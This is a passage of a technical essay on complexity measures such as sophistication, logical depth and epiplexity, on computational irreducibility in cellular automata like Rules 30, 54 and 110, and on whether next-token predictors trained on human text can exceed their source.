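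Adding chance to the rule doesn't make the output highly sophisticated either. Aaronson and colleagues consider any short program that makes random choices, including their coffee simulation. The set of all outputs about as probable as the actual one can serve as a model for that output. The program and the level of probability specify this set in a few bits, and the output is almost certainly a typical member. They conclude that sophistication never becomes large for systems like the coffee cup. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but the only known way to produce one is a diagonal argument, which builds a string to differ from everything on a list.

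*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) connects sophistication and depth through the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before halting. Roughly, the depth of a string is the Busy Beaver function of its sophistication. That function eventually outgrows every function a program can compute, so the near-shortest descriptions of a highly sophisticated string take extremely long to unpack.

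Finzi and colleagues show that the simplest way to repair the definition with a time limit fails, although Aaronson and colleagues suggested that versions with limited resources might suit physical systems better. With the simplest version, a short program that runs any other program and stops it at the time limit would count as an adequate model for every string. The rest of the description would then count as noise, and every string would have the same very low sophistication.

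### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues start from a source of data instead of a single string. A source X produces strings of n bits with various probabilities. A model of the source is a program P that gives each string x a probability P(x) and can also draw samples, and that does either within a time limit T. With such a model one can encode x in about log₂ 1/P(x) bits, so a string with probability 1/8 takes three bits. The full cost of describing the data has two parts:

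|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the model in bits, and E is the average over the strings the source produces. The epiplexity of the source is the length of the model that makes the sum smallest, among all models that keep to the time limit. The time-bounded entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using that model. Epiplexity is thus the amount of structure worth storing in a model, and time-bounded entropy is what remains unpredictable.

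Suppose a regularity takes 500 bits to write into the model and saves half a bit on each example. With 400 examples it saves only 200 bits, so the best model leaves it out. With 4,000 examples it saves 2,000 bits, so the best model includes it. This is why epiplexity usually grows with the amount of data.

Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program gives every string the same probability and no other program does better. A source that prints either 0101… or 1010… with equal chance has almost no time-bounded entropy or epiplexity. A source has high epiplexity only if a long model shortens the description of the data by more bits than the model adds.

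Raising the time limit cannot increase the sum of structure and randomness, because every model that was fast enough before still is. But it may admit a model that was previously too slow, which can change how the sum is divided between the two. The same source can therefore look random to one observer and simple to another with more time.

The clearest case is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches k random bits into a longer string of n bits. No polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage, ε. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output has a time-bounded entropy of more than n − 2 − nε bits and an epiplexity of at most c + nε, where c is a constant. If a generator stretches 256 bits into a million and ε is small enough to ignore, the output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most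 256 bits plus a constant, while its time-bounded entropy is about a million bits.

The proof turns any fast model P that compresses the generator's output into a test for telling that output apart from coin tosses. The test flags every string that P would shorten by at least t bits, which means every string to which P assigns a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁾. Probabilities add up to 1, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ such strings, and the test flags a string of coin tosses with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. The probability of flagging the generator's output can be at most ε higher, because otherwise the test would break the generator's security. Adding up the cases from t = 1 to n shows that P saves at most 1 + nε bits on average. Describing the data as coin tosses takes n bits plus a constant, and the entropy alone accounts for nearly all of that, so hardly anything is left for structure.

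By this measure, a short deterministic program can turn a few hundred bits into a million, although by Kolmogorov complexity it adds almost nothing. Both results are correct because the Kolmogorov bound assumes an observer with unlimited time, who could try every seed, while the theorem assumes one with limited time. For the time-limited observer, the program adds only randomness, with no structure to learn.

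The theorem assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers accept this assumption, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is a pseudorandom generator either, so its place on these measures has to be tested by experiment.

### The measurement on Rules 15, 30 and 54

Finzi and colleagues trained language models of various sizes, all using the GPT-2 design, to predict the behaviour of three elementary automata with 64 cells each. They began with a random row, ran the rule for 1,000 steps to get past the early behaviour, and gave the resulting row to the model, which had to predict the row 48 steps later. They estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens (units of data) of final rows. Because the model was given the input row, that row's randomness didn't count towards the result.

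Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's old colour. After 48 steps the reversals cancel, and the row is the starting row shifted 48 places to the right. Under Rule 54, a cell changes colour if at least one of its neighbours is black, and otherwise keeps its colour.

| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (class II) | Errors fell quickly and levelled off | Low | Low |
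| 30 (class III) | No progress | As high as possible | Almost none |
| 54 (class IV) | Slow, continued progress | Medium | High |

All three rules take eight bits to specify and ran for the same number of steps, so neither length nor running time can explain the differences. Rule 54 has structure that a model can learn without following every cell. Martínez and Adamatzky (2014) catalogue its gliders in *Complete Characterization of Structure of Rule 54*. There are four basic kinds, as well as larger patterns called guns that keep emitting gliders. According to *Computation and Universality*, only about 10 per cent of collisions between two gliders destroy both, so many gliders last.

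The structure also depends on the starting row. From a single black cell, Rule 54 produces no gliders, only a simple pattern whose rows alternate between repetitions of 1000 and of 1110.

An appendix to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes Rule 54 as proven universal, which appears to be a mistake. In 2013, *Computation and Universality* reported that researchers believed Rule 54 was universal but that nobody had yet offered a proof. Cook's proof is for Rule 110. The measurement doesn't depend on whether Rule 54 is universal, because it concerns what the models learned from these runs, not what the rule could compute from a specially prepared row.

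The estimates themselves need more caution. Finzi and colleagues search only among neural networks, because nobody can search through all programs for the best model. They measure the information that training adds to a network, because counting every digit of its weights would greatly overstate how much it had learned.

The simpler of the two methods adds up how far the model's loss is above its final value throughout training. The loss is the number of bits the model needs to encode each new piece of data. The total is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for simple data, because the loss falls at once. It is large when the loss falls slowly over a long time. The method is quick, but the argument for it isn't rigorous.

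For the three rules, they used the other method, which trains a second network on data generated by the first and counts the bits needed to transmit those data. This gives an actual code for the second network, but typically takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler method. The simpler method usually gives totals several times larger, though the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method provides a low-compute signal for each batch of data that could steer training directly.

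A more serious problem is that the definition covers all programs within the time limit, while the experiment covers only networks of one design, trained in one way. Finzi and colleagues list this among their sources of error and expect such errors to be minor in most cases, but the error is large for these automata. Running any of the rules for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 look-ups in an eight-entry table, far fewer operations than even their smallest networks perform on a row. A short program that runs the rule would be well within the time limit and would predict every final row perfectly. By the strict definition, all three rules would therefore have low epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy.

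So the table shows what these networks could learn from the data, not what every observer with the same amount of computation could learn. The definition allows this reading, because Finzi and colleagues say one may restrict the programs to those a particular training method can reach. In a separate experiment with Rule 54, the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly once some networks had enough computation to work through intermediate rows. Similarly, *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of simulated market data can collapse if the learner has the simulator's code.

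### What nobody can prove about complex outputs

Assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that for some sources, epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the data. For a million bits, log₂ n is only about 20. They call this guarantee a very modest amount of structure, well short of the growth they estimate for some natural data.

The proof pairs random inputs with the outputs of a function that depends on a secret key. A model that stores the key predicts the outputs perfectly. Counting the possible short models shows that, for some keys, none of them predicts the outputs as well. But the count rules out only models no longer than about the logarithm of the key's length, and it doesn't identify any of these keys.

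Kolmogorov complexity has a similar limitation, which Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974. For any sound formal system of mathematics, there is a number L such that the system can't prove K(x) > L for any particular string x, although this is true of nearly all long strings. If the system could prove this for some string, a program could search through the system's proofs until it found such a proof, then print the string. The program has to contain the rules of the system and the number L, so its length is a constant plus roughly log₂ L. If L is large enough, the program is shorter than L bits, so the string it prints has a K below L. This contradicts the proof, and a sound system can't prove false statements, so the system can't contain such a proof. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand on typical machines. They add that the same limitation holds for sophistication,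 because a highly sophisticated string must also have a high K.

Producing a short program for an output therefore proves that the output is simple, but nobody can prove that a long output has no such program. For example, compressing a novel gives an upper limit on its complexity, and no one knows a program for it that is much shorter than the compressed text. This makes a short program implausible but doesn't rule one out. Finzi and colleagues allow that much simpler programs might reproduce natural data by simulating the laws of physics, though this would take more computation than any real observer could perform.

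For a reader or a language model with realistic limits, a novel contains both randomness and structure. Finzi and colleagues found higher epiplexity in web text than in the other two kinds of natural data they tested, chess games and small images, but structure was still only a tiny fraction of the text's total information. They didn't measure single novels.

The table below compares four outputs. The entries for the automata are for 48 steps on 64 cells and an observer who can see the starting row. Their last two measures refer to the networks in the experiment. The entries for a novel are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

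| Measure | Periodic (Rule 15) | Rule 30 | Rule 54 | A novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Very low | Very low | Very low | Probably high, but nobody can prove it |
| Logical depth | Low: the row is a shifted copy | At most about 3,072 cell updates | At most about 3,072 cell updates | Unknown; high if Bennett's view of DNA also applies to books |
| Sophistication | Very low | Very low | Very low | Unknown |
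| Time-bounded entropy | Low | As high as possible | Medium | High |
| Epiplexity | Low | Almost none | High | Probably high for a large collection of text; unmeasured for one book |

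## When an output can be predicted without running the system

A simulator and about 40 bits are enough to specify the millionth row of Rule 30, but the obvious program needs about a trillion cell updates to produce it. Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no shortcut can find its outcome with much less work than running it.

Stephen Wolfram first discussed computational irreducibility in the early 1980s. Put simply, the only way to know an irreducible system's state after n steps is to apply its rule n times. In a 1985 paper, he conjectured that most systems are irreducible. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he allowed that an irreducible system may still have some "superficial reducibility", which saves a limited amount of work. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld remark in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006)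 that the difference between superficial and true reducibility is not well defined.

### An exact definition

Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye tried to define the idea precisely in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. For any single value of n, the fastest program is one that already contains the answer and prints it, so the definition has to concern one program that works for every n. It also can't require that program to pass through exactly the same states as the system. For example, a program could run Rule 30 with black and white exchanged, then swap the colours back at the end. It would never write a true intermediate row, but it wouldn't be a shortcut because it would still compute every step.

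They also considered the logical depth of the outputs and rejected it. If the question about step n has a yes-or-no answer, the output is a single digit, which is neither complex nor deep, however long it takes to find. No single answer can show irreducibility, so it has to lie in how the answers for successive values of n are related.

Their definition starts from a function f, where f(n) is the system's state after n steps or the answer to some question about that state. An enumerating machine computes f(n) by writing f(1), f(2) and so on in order. Let T(n) be the time the fastest such machine takes to reach f(n). The function is irreducible if every machine that computes f(n) for all n follows nearly the same path as an enumerating machine. On its way to f(n), the machine must write intermediate results r₁, r₂ and so on, and one fixed program must be able to convert each rᵢ into f(i) in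 far less time than T(i)/i, the fastest enumerating machine's average time per step.

From this, Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no machine can compute an irreducible function f more than a constant factor faster than the fastest enumerating machine. Adding the conversions to any machine that computes f turns it into an enumerating machine. The conversions take little time in total, so the new machine takes almost the same time as the original. The original therefore can't be much faster than the fastest enumerating machine.

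The definition may be too strict for whole rows. Swapping the colours of a row takes time proportional to the row's length, which for Rule 30 is already about the average time per step. Read literally, the definition would count the colour-swapping program as a different path. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) allows a conversion to take up to a fixed multiple of the average step time, which is enough for the colour swap, but the proof above relies on the smaller allowance.

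Nobody has proved that a particular system meets the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye list candidates, including Rule 30, Rule 110 and the nth prime number, but *Explaining Emergence* still describes Rule 110's irreducibility as something to be demonstrated. Another candidate, 2ⁿ written in base 10, looks like a poor one. You can reach 2¹⁰²⁴ by starting from 1 and doubling 1,024 times, but starting from 2 and squaring ten times takes far less work with fast multiplication methods. In binary, 2ⁿ is a 1 followed by n zeros. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work by Reisinger and colleagues suggesting that irreducibility may depend on how a problem is represented.

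### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Rule 90 has a shortcut that anyone can carry out by hand. Under this rule, a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If black is 1 and white is 0, the new cell is the sum of its two neighbours, reduced to 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Each number in Pascal's triangle is also the sum of the two above it. So the pattern from one black cell is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black and the even numbers in white, plus a white cell between neighbouring entries. For example, the line 1 4 6 4 1 becomes 1 0 0 0 1 before the extra white cells are added.

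If we count from zero, entry k in line n of the triangle is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), and its cell lies 2k − n places to the right of the centre. A nineteenth-century theorem by Édouard Lucas implies that C(n, k) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1.

For example, step number 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary. Entry number 8 is 1000 in binary, and the step number also has a 1 in the fourth digit from the right, so the cell 984 cells to the left of the centre is black. Entry number 4 is 100 in binary, and the step number has a 0 in the third digit from the right, so the cell 992 cells to the left is white. Each result takes a comparison of ten digits instead of about a million cell updates.

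The shortcut also works for other starting rows, because the patterns from separate black cells add together, again keeping only whether each sum is odd or even. After 1,024 steps, each cell depends on only the two cells in the starting row that are 1,024 places to its left and right.

In Rule 30, a cell becomes black when p + q + r + qr is odd and white when it is even, where p, q and r are the old colours of the left, middle and right cells, with black as 1 and white as 0. Without the product qr, this is Rule 150, which has shortcuts like those of Rule 90. For example, counting the starting row as row 1, the nth cell in the column beside Rule 150's centre is black exactly when n, in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros. With the product, the pattern grown from several black cells is no longer always the sum of the patterns grown from each one. Wolfram reports in *Announcing the Rule 30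 Prizes* that the formulas for several steps at once keep getting more complicated, with no sign of simplifying.

### The Rule 30 prizes

In that 2019 announcement, Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about Rule 30's centre column, the cells directly below the first black one.

| Question | What is known from running the rule |
|---|---|
| Does the column stay non-periodic for ever? | It does not become periodic in the first billion steps |
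| Are black and white equally common in the long run? | The first billion cells contain 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white |
| Does finding the nth cell take at least about n operations? | Running the rule directly takes about n² |

The small excess of black cells is unremarkable, because a billion fair coin tosses would differ from an even split by at least this much about one time in nine.

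On the first question, Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. Her proof uses the fact that a cell's old and new colours, together with the old colour of its right-hand neighbour, determine the old colour of its left-hand neighbour. Two adjacent columns therefore determine every column to their left. If both repeated from some step onwards, every column to their left would repeat too, with the same period. But a column far enough to the left stays white for longer than that period, then turns black when the pattern reaches it. Nobody has extended the argument to a single column.

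Three papers from September 2026 add partial results, and none claims a prize. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) shows that the centre column can't settle on one colour for ever, but doesn't rule out a repeating pattern with any longer period.

*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) gives evidence on whether Rule 30 has a shortcut like Rule 150's. A machine that reads the binary digits of n from last to first, with no memory except its current state, needs only four states to compute cell n of Rule 150's centre column. The first 131,072 cells of Rule 30's centre column are enough to prove that any such machine for the whole column needs at least 8,191 states. This rules out a small digit-reading shortcut but not other kinds of shortcut.

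*Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) gives a shortcut for computing cells on a single diagonal of the pattern, but not for the centre column. Once someone has worked out a description of a diagonal, the work of finding its nth cell grows only with the logarithm of n. But the centre column crosses a new diagonal at every step, and the descriptions grow quickly, in one form from 105 terms to 64,939 over 24 diagonals. The paper gives no lower bound on the work needed to find a centre cell.

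Wolfram strongly suspects that no method takes fewer than n operations. He has searched for one with neural networks, and for regularities with many statistical tests, but found neither. His own comparison with the digits of π shows why failed searches are weak evidence. Until the 1990s, people assumed that computing the nth digit required computing all the earlier ones, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to avoid this. According to Wolfram, Plouffe's method still takes at least about n operations, so skipping the earlier digits doesn't save much time.

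### What is proved for Rule 110

Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that predicting t steps of the rule is P-complete, which is a weaker result than irreducibility. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer, doing one operation at a time, can solve in polynomial time. Predicting a cell of any elementary automaton is in P because one can run the automaton. *Life Without Death is P-complete* (2018) gives a general count, by which running it takes about t² operations in sequence, or about t rounds on a parallel computer that updates all the cells at once.

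Some problems allow far greater parallel savings. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. For a million steps, the square of the base-2 logarithm is about 400. Predicting Rule 90 is in NC, but predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which means that every problem in P can be translated into it efficiently. If predicting Rule 110 were also in NC, every problem in P would be too, and the two classes would be the same. Most computer scientists believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it.

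Even if P and NC differ, someone might cut the sequential work from t² to t¹·⁵, or the parallel time from t to √t. The result also concerns the problem over all starting rows, so some rows, such as the all-white row, can be easy to predict.

Simulations of Rule 30 can also be made modestly faster. *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (2024) speeds up one-dimensional automata by composing the rule with itself, so that one look-up in a larger table advances a cell by several steps. For an elementary rule, a two-step table covers five cells and has 32 entries, while a ten-step table covers 21 cells and has about two million. Because the table grows exponentially with the number of steps, that number can grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the running time before the table takes more work than it saves.

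Hashlife, an algorithm that Bill Gosper published in 1984 for the Game of Life, can save far more computation. In Life, influence travels at most one cell per step, so a square of 1,024 by 1,024 cells determines the state of its central 512 by 512 cells 256 steps later, whatever lies outside. Hashlife computes this result once, stores it, and looks it up whenever the same pattern appears again, at any place or time. It builds the results for large squares from stored results for smaller ones, and doubling a square's width doubles the number of steps it can skip.

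A gun that emits gliders at regular intervals keeps producing the same squares, so Hashlife can jump billions of steps ahead in little time. In a disordered pattern few squares recur, and storing them may take more time than it saves. Life is universal, so a universal system can still have huge shortcuts for particular starting patterns. Universality does limit shortcuts that work for every input. Zwirn and Delahaye show that no method can speed up an efficient universal Turing machine on all its inputs by more than about the square of a logarithm.

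### Chaos, undecidability and NP-hardness

Irreducibility is different from chaos, in which small errors in the starting state grow. Rule 90 has this sensitivity, because the effects of changing one cell in the starting row spread one place further in each direction at every step. A forecaster who has that cell wrong will make mistakes far away, but one who knows the row exactly can still use the shortcut. Rule 30 is laborious to predict from a single black cell, even though that starting row is known exactly.

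Undecidability concerns questions with no time limit, such as whether a pattern in the Game of Life will ever die out. No program can answer this correctly for every pattern, because Life can simulate any computer and such a program would solve the halting problem. A pattern's state after a million steps is decidable, since one can run it and look. Irreducibility concerns how much computation it takes to answer a finite question like this.

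Israeli and Goldenfeld knowingly use "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably because they lack a better definition. This lets them say that Rule 110 has been proven irreducible. Under Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, whether Rule 110 is irreducible is still an open question.

NP-hardness usually comes from search. Wolfram notes that one can construct an automaton for which the problem Aaronson studied, whether any starting row leads to a given final row, is NP-complete. No known method always avoids an exponential search. Running the same automaton forwards for n steps from a given row of n cells takes only about n² updates. An irreducible process may have no shortcut, but predicting its output never takes more computation than running it.

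### Coarse-graining

So far the task has been to find the exact colour of particular cells. Physicists rarely need that much detail. For example, they can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried the same approach on all 256 elementary automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). Their 2006 paper gives the method and results at greater length.

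They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a summary colour, using fewer summary colours than there are possible blocks. Then they checked whether a block's summary colour after N steps depends only on the current summary colours of that block and its two neighbours. If it does, the summaries follow a simpler rule. Summarising the starting row and running the simpler rule then gives exactly the same result as running the original automaton and summarising at the end. If two starting rows with the same summaries lead to different summaries after N steps, the attempt fails and one has to try another block size or way of summarising.

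Rule 146, a class III rule, makes a cell black when its neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001. Suppose the cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only if all three cells are black. Under Rule 146, a run of three black cells arises only from a run of five one step earlier, which arises only from a run of seven, which arises only from a run of nine. A block is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours are black now. This means that every three steps of Rule 146 update the blocks by one step of Rule 128, a class I rule under which solid black regions shrink at a steady rate. Rule 128 has an obvious shortcut, because a block is black after t of these larger steps exactly when it and the t blocks on either side were black at the start.

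The simpler rule discards nearly all the detail. In a random starting row, one block in eight is all black. The expected share falls to one in 512 after three steps and one in 32,768 after six. The simpler rule soon correctly predicts "not all black" almost everywhere, while the individual cells still look random.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, including some from each of Wolfram's classes. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, with their mirror images and colour reversals. The failure on Rule 30 matters because that rule is Wolfram's main example of irreducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that the failures reflected limited computing power rather than something deeper, but they couldn't tell. Their search for two-colour summaries was exhaustive only for blocks of up to four cells.

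The figure of 240 also combines very different results. Some summaries drop only differences that would soon have disappeared anyway. For Rule 110, a summary of this kind can merge two of the 64 possible blocks of six cells into one colour. With blocks of twelve, it can eliminate 1,131 of 4,096 colours. These summaries preserve the automaton's long-run behaviour, which remains as complicated as before.

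Other summaries, such as the one for Rule 146, drop differences that would have kept spreading. Only summaries of this kind can turn a complicated rule into a simple one. Israeli and Goldenfeld also reduced Rule 110 to Rule 0, using the fact that Rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010. If that block counts as black and all other five-cell blocks count as white, the summary row is white from the first summary step onwards. The prediction is perfect, but we learn from it only that an impossible pattern does not appear, and Israeli and Goldenfeld concede that the example is trivial.

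Rule 184, a simple model of traffic on one lane, gives a more useful summary. A black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. With blocks of two, the summary colours stand for no cars, one car and two cars. The simpler rule shows where the road is empty, where traffic flows freely and where there are jams, but not exactly where each car is. Israeli and Goldenfeld also had modest success with Albert and Culik's 14-colour universal automaton. They filled in the entries its designers had left open and found a four-colour summary that never changes. It tracks three kinds of persistent structure and leaves out everything more complicated.

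They also argue that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. They tested 10,000 random rules for each combination of block size and number of colours, and the share of rules with at least one impossible block approached 100 per cent as the blocks grew. But an impossible block guarantees only the trivial kind of coarse-graining that Rule 110 has. They address whether most rules also have a useful one with a conjecture and some smaller experiments.

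### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram accepts that many irreducible systems have pockets of reducibility, meaning parts or features that one can predict with little computation. Rule 30 has some near its edges. When it starts from one black cell, the rightmost cell of every row is black, and from the first step onwards the cell beside it alternates between black and white. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) uses such regularities to compute the 121 rightmost diagonals as far as row 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion rows down.

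On the left side, the diagonals eventually repeat. Wolfram found that over about the first 100,000 steps, the boundary between order and disorder moved left by about a quarter of a cell per step, while the pattern's edge moved left by a whole cell per step. The orderly region therefore covered about three-quarters of the left half. Nobody has proved that the boundary will never move back across the centre.

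Rule 110 allows a different kind of shortcut. Some blocks of cells disappear after the first few steps because the rule can't produce them, so a table for advancing whole blocks can leave them out. With blocks of 21 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld needed only about 3 per cent of the full table. They call this superficial reducibility because, at any given block size, it reduces the effort by only a constant factor. They add that the reducibility would no longer be superficial if the share of impossible blocks approached 100 per cent as the blocks grew.

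Calling a system irreducible means little without stating the question and the acceptable error. Suppose Rule 30 runs for a trillion steps from one black cell. The cell beside the right edge will be white, as it is after every even number of steps. If the trend of the first billion cells in the centre column continues, about half the cells in that column will be black, so a forecaster who accepts a small error can predict the proportion without any computation. But no known method finds the exact colour of the last cell in that column with far fewer than 10²⁴ cell updates.

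## Whether a model can hold more structure than the source of its data

A forecaster who lacks the computing power to run a system step by step needs another way to predict it. For a cellular automaton, that could mean learning how its gliders move and collide. This knowledge may take far more space to write down than the rule that produces the gliders. Similarly, a language model that learns to predict human text might need structure that the writers never used. Many people think instead that a model can hold only what its source put into the data, so a model trained on human writing can't surpass the people who wrote it.

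### The argument for a ceiling

In March 2023 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel put this view to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI. He suggested that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. (In text, a token is usually a word or part of one.) Sutskever granted that it looks that way on the surface, but he disputed the claim. Set out in full, the argument runs:

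1. Training fits a model to the process that made its data.
2. The best possible fit is that process itself.
3. Processing data can't add information to them.
4. So a model trained on human text can't exceed the humans who wrote it.

The claim about training is sound. Suppose the source produces a text x with probability Q(x), and the model gives it probability P(x). The model's average loss, in bits, is

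E[log₂ 1/P(x)] = H(Q) + D(Q‖P)

H(Q) is the entropy of the source, which is the average loss when predicting with Q itself. D(Q‖P) is the extra loss from predicting with P instead. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q agree, so no model can have a lower average loss than Q. For a coin that lands heads three times in four, a model that gives heads a probability of 3/4 has an average loss of about 0.81 bits per toss, while a model that gives heads a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit.

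The claim about processing rests on a theorem, the data processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that people collected about it, and Y anything that someone computes from X alone. Then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

Here I(W; X) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about W. This is a real limit. If nobody recorded how a coin landed and nothing else depends on it, no model trained on the records can recover the result.

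But mutual information does not account for computation. Suppose W is the smaller of two large primes and X is their product. A number has only one prime factorisation, so X already determines W. By this measure, a program that takes years to factor X adds no information, even though nobody could have used W before the program finished.

The premise that the best fit is the process itself fails once computation is limited. It still holds for the probabilities, since no P fits better than Q, but not for the programs that produce them. The source only has to draw samples, while a predictor has to work out how probable each next token is, given the tokens so far. With unlimited time, the predictor could run the source on every possible set of random choices and count the results, so it would need little beyond the source's own program. With less time, it needs another method, which may appear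 nowhere in the source. If no method can compute Q in the time available, the predictor has to approximate it, and a good approximation may need a longer description than the source.

A weaker form of the inequality still holds when the observer's time is limited. Finzi and colleagues consider one-to-one transformations that a short, fast program can undo. Such a transformation adds little more than the length of that program to the total of structure and randomness, provided the observer has enough extra time to run it. Rule 15 is an example, because shifting the row back and reversing the colours undoes it. Finzi and colleagues therefore advise people who make synthetic data to avoid transformations with simple, fast inverses.

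### Predicting compared with writing

In Sutskever's best-known example, from 2019, a model reads a murder mystery up to the point near the end where the text names the criminal. Sutskever argues that if the model can predict the name, it must have worked out from the evidence who did it. The author didn't have to work this out, because she could choose the murderer first and then plant the clues.

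In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Sutskever concludes more broadly that a network that compresses text very well learns some representation of the process that produced it. The murder mystery supports this only for a model that predicts very well. A weaker model could often guess the culprit's name by using the pattern that the least suspicious guest tends to be guilty, and that would lower its loss too.

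In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023), who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gives more extreme cases. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Anyone can write such a line by choosing the primes first, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict them. Scientists report the result of an experiment after seeing it, while the model has to predict it. People can spend hours revising a text, but the model has a fixed number of calculation steps for each token. Yudkowsky adds that predicting a person's mistakes is different from being prone to them, because the predictor has to work out which mistake comes next.

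*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors who write up cases of a new disease that they don't understand. They can record that a patient arrived with a cough and later ran a fever without knowing why. To predict the next symptom, a model would have to learn how the disease behaves, which the doctors don't know. The process that produced the text therefore includes the disease as well as the doctors, and even a perfect copy of that process would not be limited to what the doctors understood.

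Yudkowsky goes further and calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Several readers who accept his general point reject this claim. One objects that being human is not a task with a fixed level of success, since more intelligent people do better at it. Another points out that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a given system will reach. A third complains that the title is about what the models are, while the argument is only about what training requires of them.

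These objections don't change the main point that training keeps rewarding better prediction after a model reaches human level. That is enough to refute the ceiling argument, but it doesn't show that a model will gain any particular ability. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models obviously won't factor large numbers, however much training would reward it.

Finzi and colleagues tested how much the direction of prediction matters. They trained networks on pairs of rows separated by eight steps of Rule 30. The networks learned to predict the later row from the earlier one as well as possible, but they never reached the best possible loss when predicting the earlier row from the later one. For an observer with unlimited computation, describing the two rows takes the same number of bits in either order. Finzi and colleagues also prove that the number of bits can differ between the two orders for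 polynomial-time observers, if some one-way functions are one-to-one.

They describe Rule 30 as a function that people believe is hard to reverse, but that difficulty is doubtful for complete rows. Jen's proof about columns uses a property of the rule that lets someone who guesses two adjacent cells of the previous row fill in the rest from right to left, and there are only four guesses to check at each step. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what these networks could learn than of how hard the problem is.

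### What models learned from short programs

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues built a source that hides part of its input from the model. The source picks a random row of 32 cells and runs Rule 30 for four steps. The model sees the starting row without its first h cells and has to predict the final row, cell by cell. The source's program is short because it only runs the rule and deletes h cells, but the model has to account for all 2ʰ possible combinations of the missing cells.

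With one hidden cell, there are two candidates for the final row, and they differ in at most nine places. The model can predict every cell before the first difference. At that cell it has to guess, which adds one bit to the loss, and the cell's actual colour then shows which candidate is right. Different values of the hidden cells always give different final rows, because under Rule 30 a change in a cell's left-hand neighbour alone always changes the cell's new colour, so the right-hand edge of any difference keeps moving right. The best possible loss is therefore exactly h bits per row.

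The models reached that loss for every h tested, from 0 to 5, but the computation needed for training grew exponentially with h. This fits a model that runs all 2ʰ candidates and drops those that conflict with the cells it has seen. Finzi and colleagues infer this method from the training curves rather than from inspecting the networks. The measured epiplexity, their estimate of the structure a model learns, also rose with h. The exponential growth need not continue for much longer gaps, because each final cell depends on only nine starting cells. A program could therefore move along the row, tracking the possibilities for only the latest eight.

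A second source produces sequences from a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. The chain has eight symbols, so a table with eight rows gives all the probabilities. For each example, the source generates a new random table and uses it to produce 512 symbols. The model receives the table with h rows missing, followed by the sequence.

When a symbol's row is visible, the model can look up the probabilities. When the row is missing, it has to estimate them from the sequence. If the symbol C has appeared 20 times and A has followed it 12 times, the model can estimate that A has about a 60 per cent chance of following the next C. The source never estimates probabilities, because it always has the whole table. Whenever some rows were visible and others missing, the final loss matched what a model could achieve by combining the two methods. The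 models learned to look up probabilities before they learned to estimate them. Epiplexity was higher in these mixed cases than when all the rows were visible or all were missing.

This is clear evidence that training can produce a method the source does not use. It is weaker evidence of great complexity, since a programmer could write both the look-up and the counting in a few lines of code.

The third experiment compared a longer approximate description with direct simulation. The models had to predict the row that Rule 54 produces after 64 steps. Some predicted it directly. Others, which Finzi and colleagues call looped models, first wrote out intermediate rows. The most successful looped models wrote out every fourth row, 16 in all.

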